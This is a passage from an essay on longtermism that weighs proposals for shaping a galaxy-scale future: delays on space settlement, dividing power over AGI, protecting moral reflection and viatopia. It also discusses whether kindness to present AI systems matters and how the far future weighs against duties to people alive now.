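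The mechanisms MacAskill describes therefore give reason to think that *r* could be very low for certain institutions. An enforced constitution or a defensible claim to a star might last for millions of years, while an ordinary change in public opinion might not last a century. Tarsney adds that a change may persist without remaining good. If civilisations wander between good and bad states, even ensuring their survival could have an expected value close to zero. He doubts the value would be that small, because the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly.

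### What could people do about it?

Stein-Perlman thought that avoiding premature lock-in and ensuring that people launch the probes deliberately would make optimonium more likely, but he asked what anyone could do about it. MacAskill has since proposed several answers. In the forum post *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he says he hopes more work will take them "from inchoate to tractable". A reviewer, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, found his overall argument surprisingly robust but suspected that many of the proposals wouldn't have the effect he wants. Nobody can test their effects on distant galaxies, so the available evidence concerns only some of the steps leading to those effects.

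*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests delaying irreversible settlement with a temporary ban on acquiring or settling resources in space. It also suggests treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. A delay would give people longer to work out what is worth building before anyone owned the stars, and a short one should lose few resources.

A temporary ban on launching probes would be difficult to enforce. If an hour of the Sun's full output is enough to reach everywhere, a group that captured a thousandth of that output could launch all its probes in six weeks, and nobody could catch the probes afterwards. Collectors on that scale would be hard to hide, but stopping their owners would require an authority with power across the solar system, and other groups would have reason to seize that authority. The ban could also give its enforcers the secure decade they need to make their power permanent.

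Preventing seizures of power has better support. Advanced AI could make human labour worthless and give the most intelligence to whoever can pay for the most computing, according to Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends dividing power within the institutions that govern AGI, so that no country or company dominates. This should leave more people free to discover what is good and to trade with those who disagree. MacAskill also thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

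History supports the diagnosis, since rulers have often tried to eliminate rival values and have sometimes succeeded. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million. These cases don't show that particular safeguards would restrain a government with superintelligent AI. If the safeguards did work, they would reduce the risk of the worst outcomes and keep the best ones possible. But someone would still have to aim for the best outcomes, and the people who shared power might never look for the best use of a galaxy.

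Protecting moral reflection addresses that gap more directly. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends wide moral discussion before any lock-in, perhaps with help from AIs that are better than humans at ethical argument. Forethought also wants AI developers to give their systems good, reflective values rather than just make them obedient. If more people with power then want what is best, more of the galaxies should be used for it. Protecting reflection will achieve little if careful reflection leads people to different conclusions, or if they reach the right one but don't care about it.

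People might also make themselves unable to reflect. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. Similarly, social pressure could lead ordinary people to make their disgust at racism or communism permanent to prove their loyalty. A rule against irreversible changes to one's own convictions would help prevent this, but many people would see it as an attack on their freedom.

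The broadest proposal is MacAskill's viatopia, which would keep many possible futures open. One version is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully before committing to a particular future.

But a society that keeps all its options open also keeps the bad ones open. To stop anyone from seizing power or settling the stars early, viatopia would need some rules that are very hard to change, which is a limited form of lock-in. MacAskill himself warns that a few minimal moral rules could lead to much more extensive lock-in later. Viatopia is a reasonable aim but not yet a plan, since no society has balanced openness with fixed rules in this way for even a thousand years.

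One reader of the forum post noticed that this way of thinking leads back towards ordinary ethics, with its concern for peace, democracy and good government. That should reassure people who distrust arguments about galaxies, since they would still have good reasons to support many of the same policies.

### Does kindness to present AI systems help?

Some people think that being kind to today's language models would also make optimonium more likely. Stein-Perlman was sceptical and said he hadn't seen anyone write up the argument. The most plausible version is that present habits influence the first laws on digital minds, and that those laws last. However, a person can be polite to a chatbot and still support owning it. Laws could also depend much more on scientific evidence about which systems have feelings, or on the interests of the companies that sell them, than on everyday manners.

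Even if kindness did shape the law, it would mainly help to prevent mistreatment. A civilisation could protect every digital mind from suffering without asking which minds would be best to create, and so without optimising for goodness. That protection would still be enormously important, because the future might otherwise contain vast numbers of miserable servants. If present AI systems can be harmed, there is already a reason not to harm them, whatever happens in other galaxies.

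### Duties to people alive now

The same applies to people. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. They use this principle to support concern for the distant future, but it also supports concern for the present. A child's death this year is as bad for the child as a similar death in another galaxy ten billion years from now. Adding 10^22 star systems to the total reduces the child's share of it but doesn't make the death less bad.

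Someone who wants only to maximise total value will answer that money spent here can't also be spent on the galaxies. In Tarsney's example, $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements would save about 333 people, at his estimate of $3,000 per life. If the same money went towards helping civilisation survive the next thousand years, it would have a two in a hundred trillion chance of making the difference. Another estimate he cites implies a chance of about one in ten million. Even at that higher figure, many people will think that they owe more to 333 people they can certainly save.

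People can think near-term concerns still matter without denying that the galaxies do. We have duties to keep promises, care for our children and help people in danger, and hardly anyone believes these duties depend on how much of the universe's value is at stake. Forethought accepts that people have special obligations to those alive now, but adds that these obligations generally favour work on survival, since a catastrophe would kill people alive now too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill describes improving the long-term future as "a key moral priority of our time", which allows for other priorities.

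*The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) suggests that longtermism may also be relevant to fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. A diplomat negotiating a space treaty may have to think about other galaxies, but a nurse deciding which patient to treat first usually doesn't.

Present duties also limit what people may do for the sake of a galaxy-scale future. MacAskill says he isn't claiming that people should always maximise the good, whatever the means. Someone who seized power to fill the universe with optimonium would wrong the people they ruled, even if they were right about what optimonium was.
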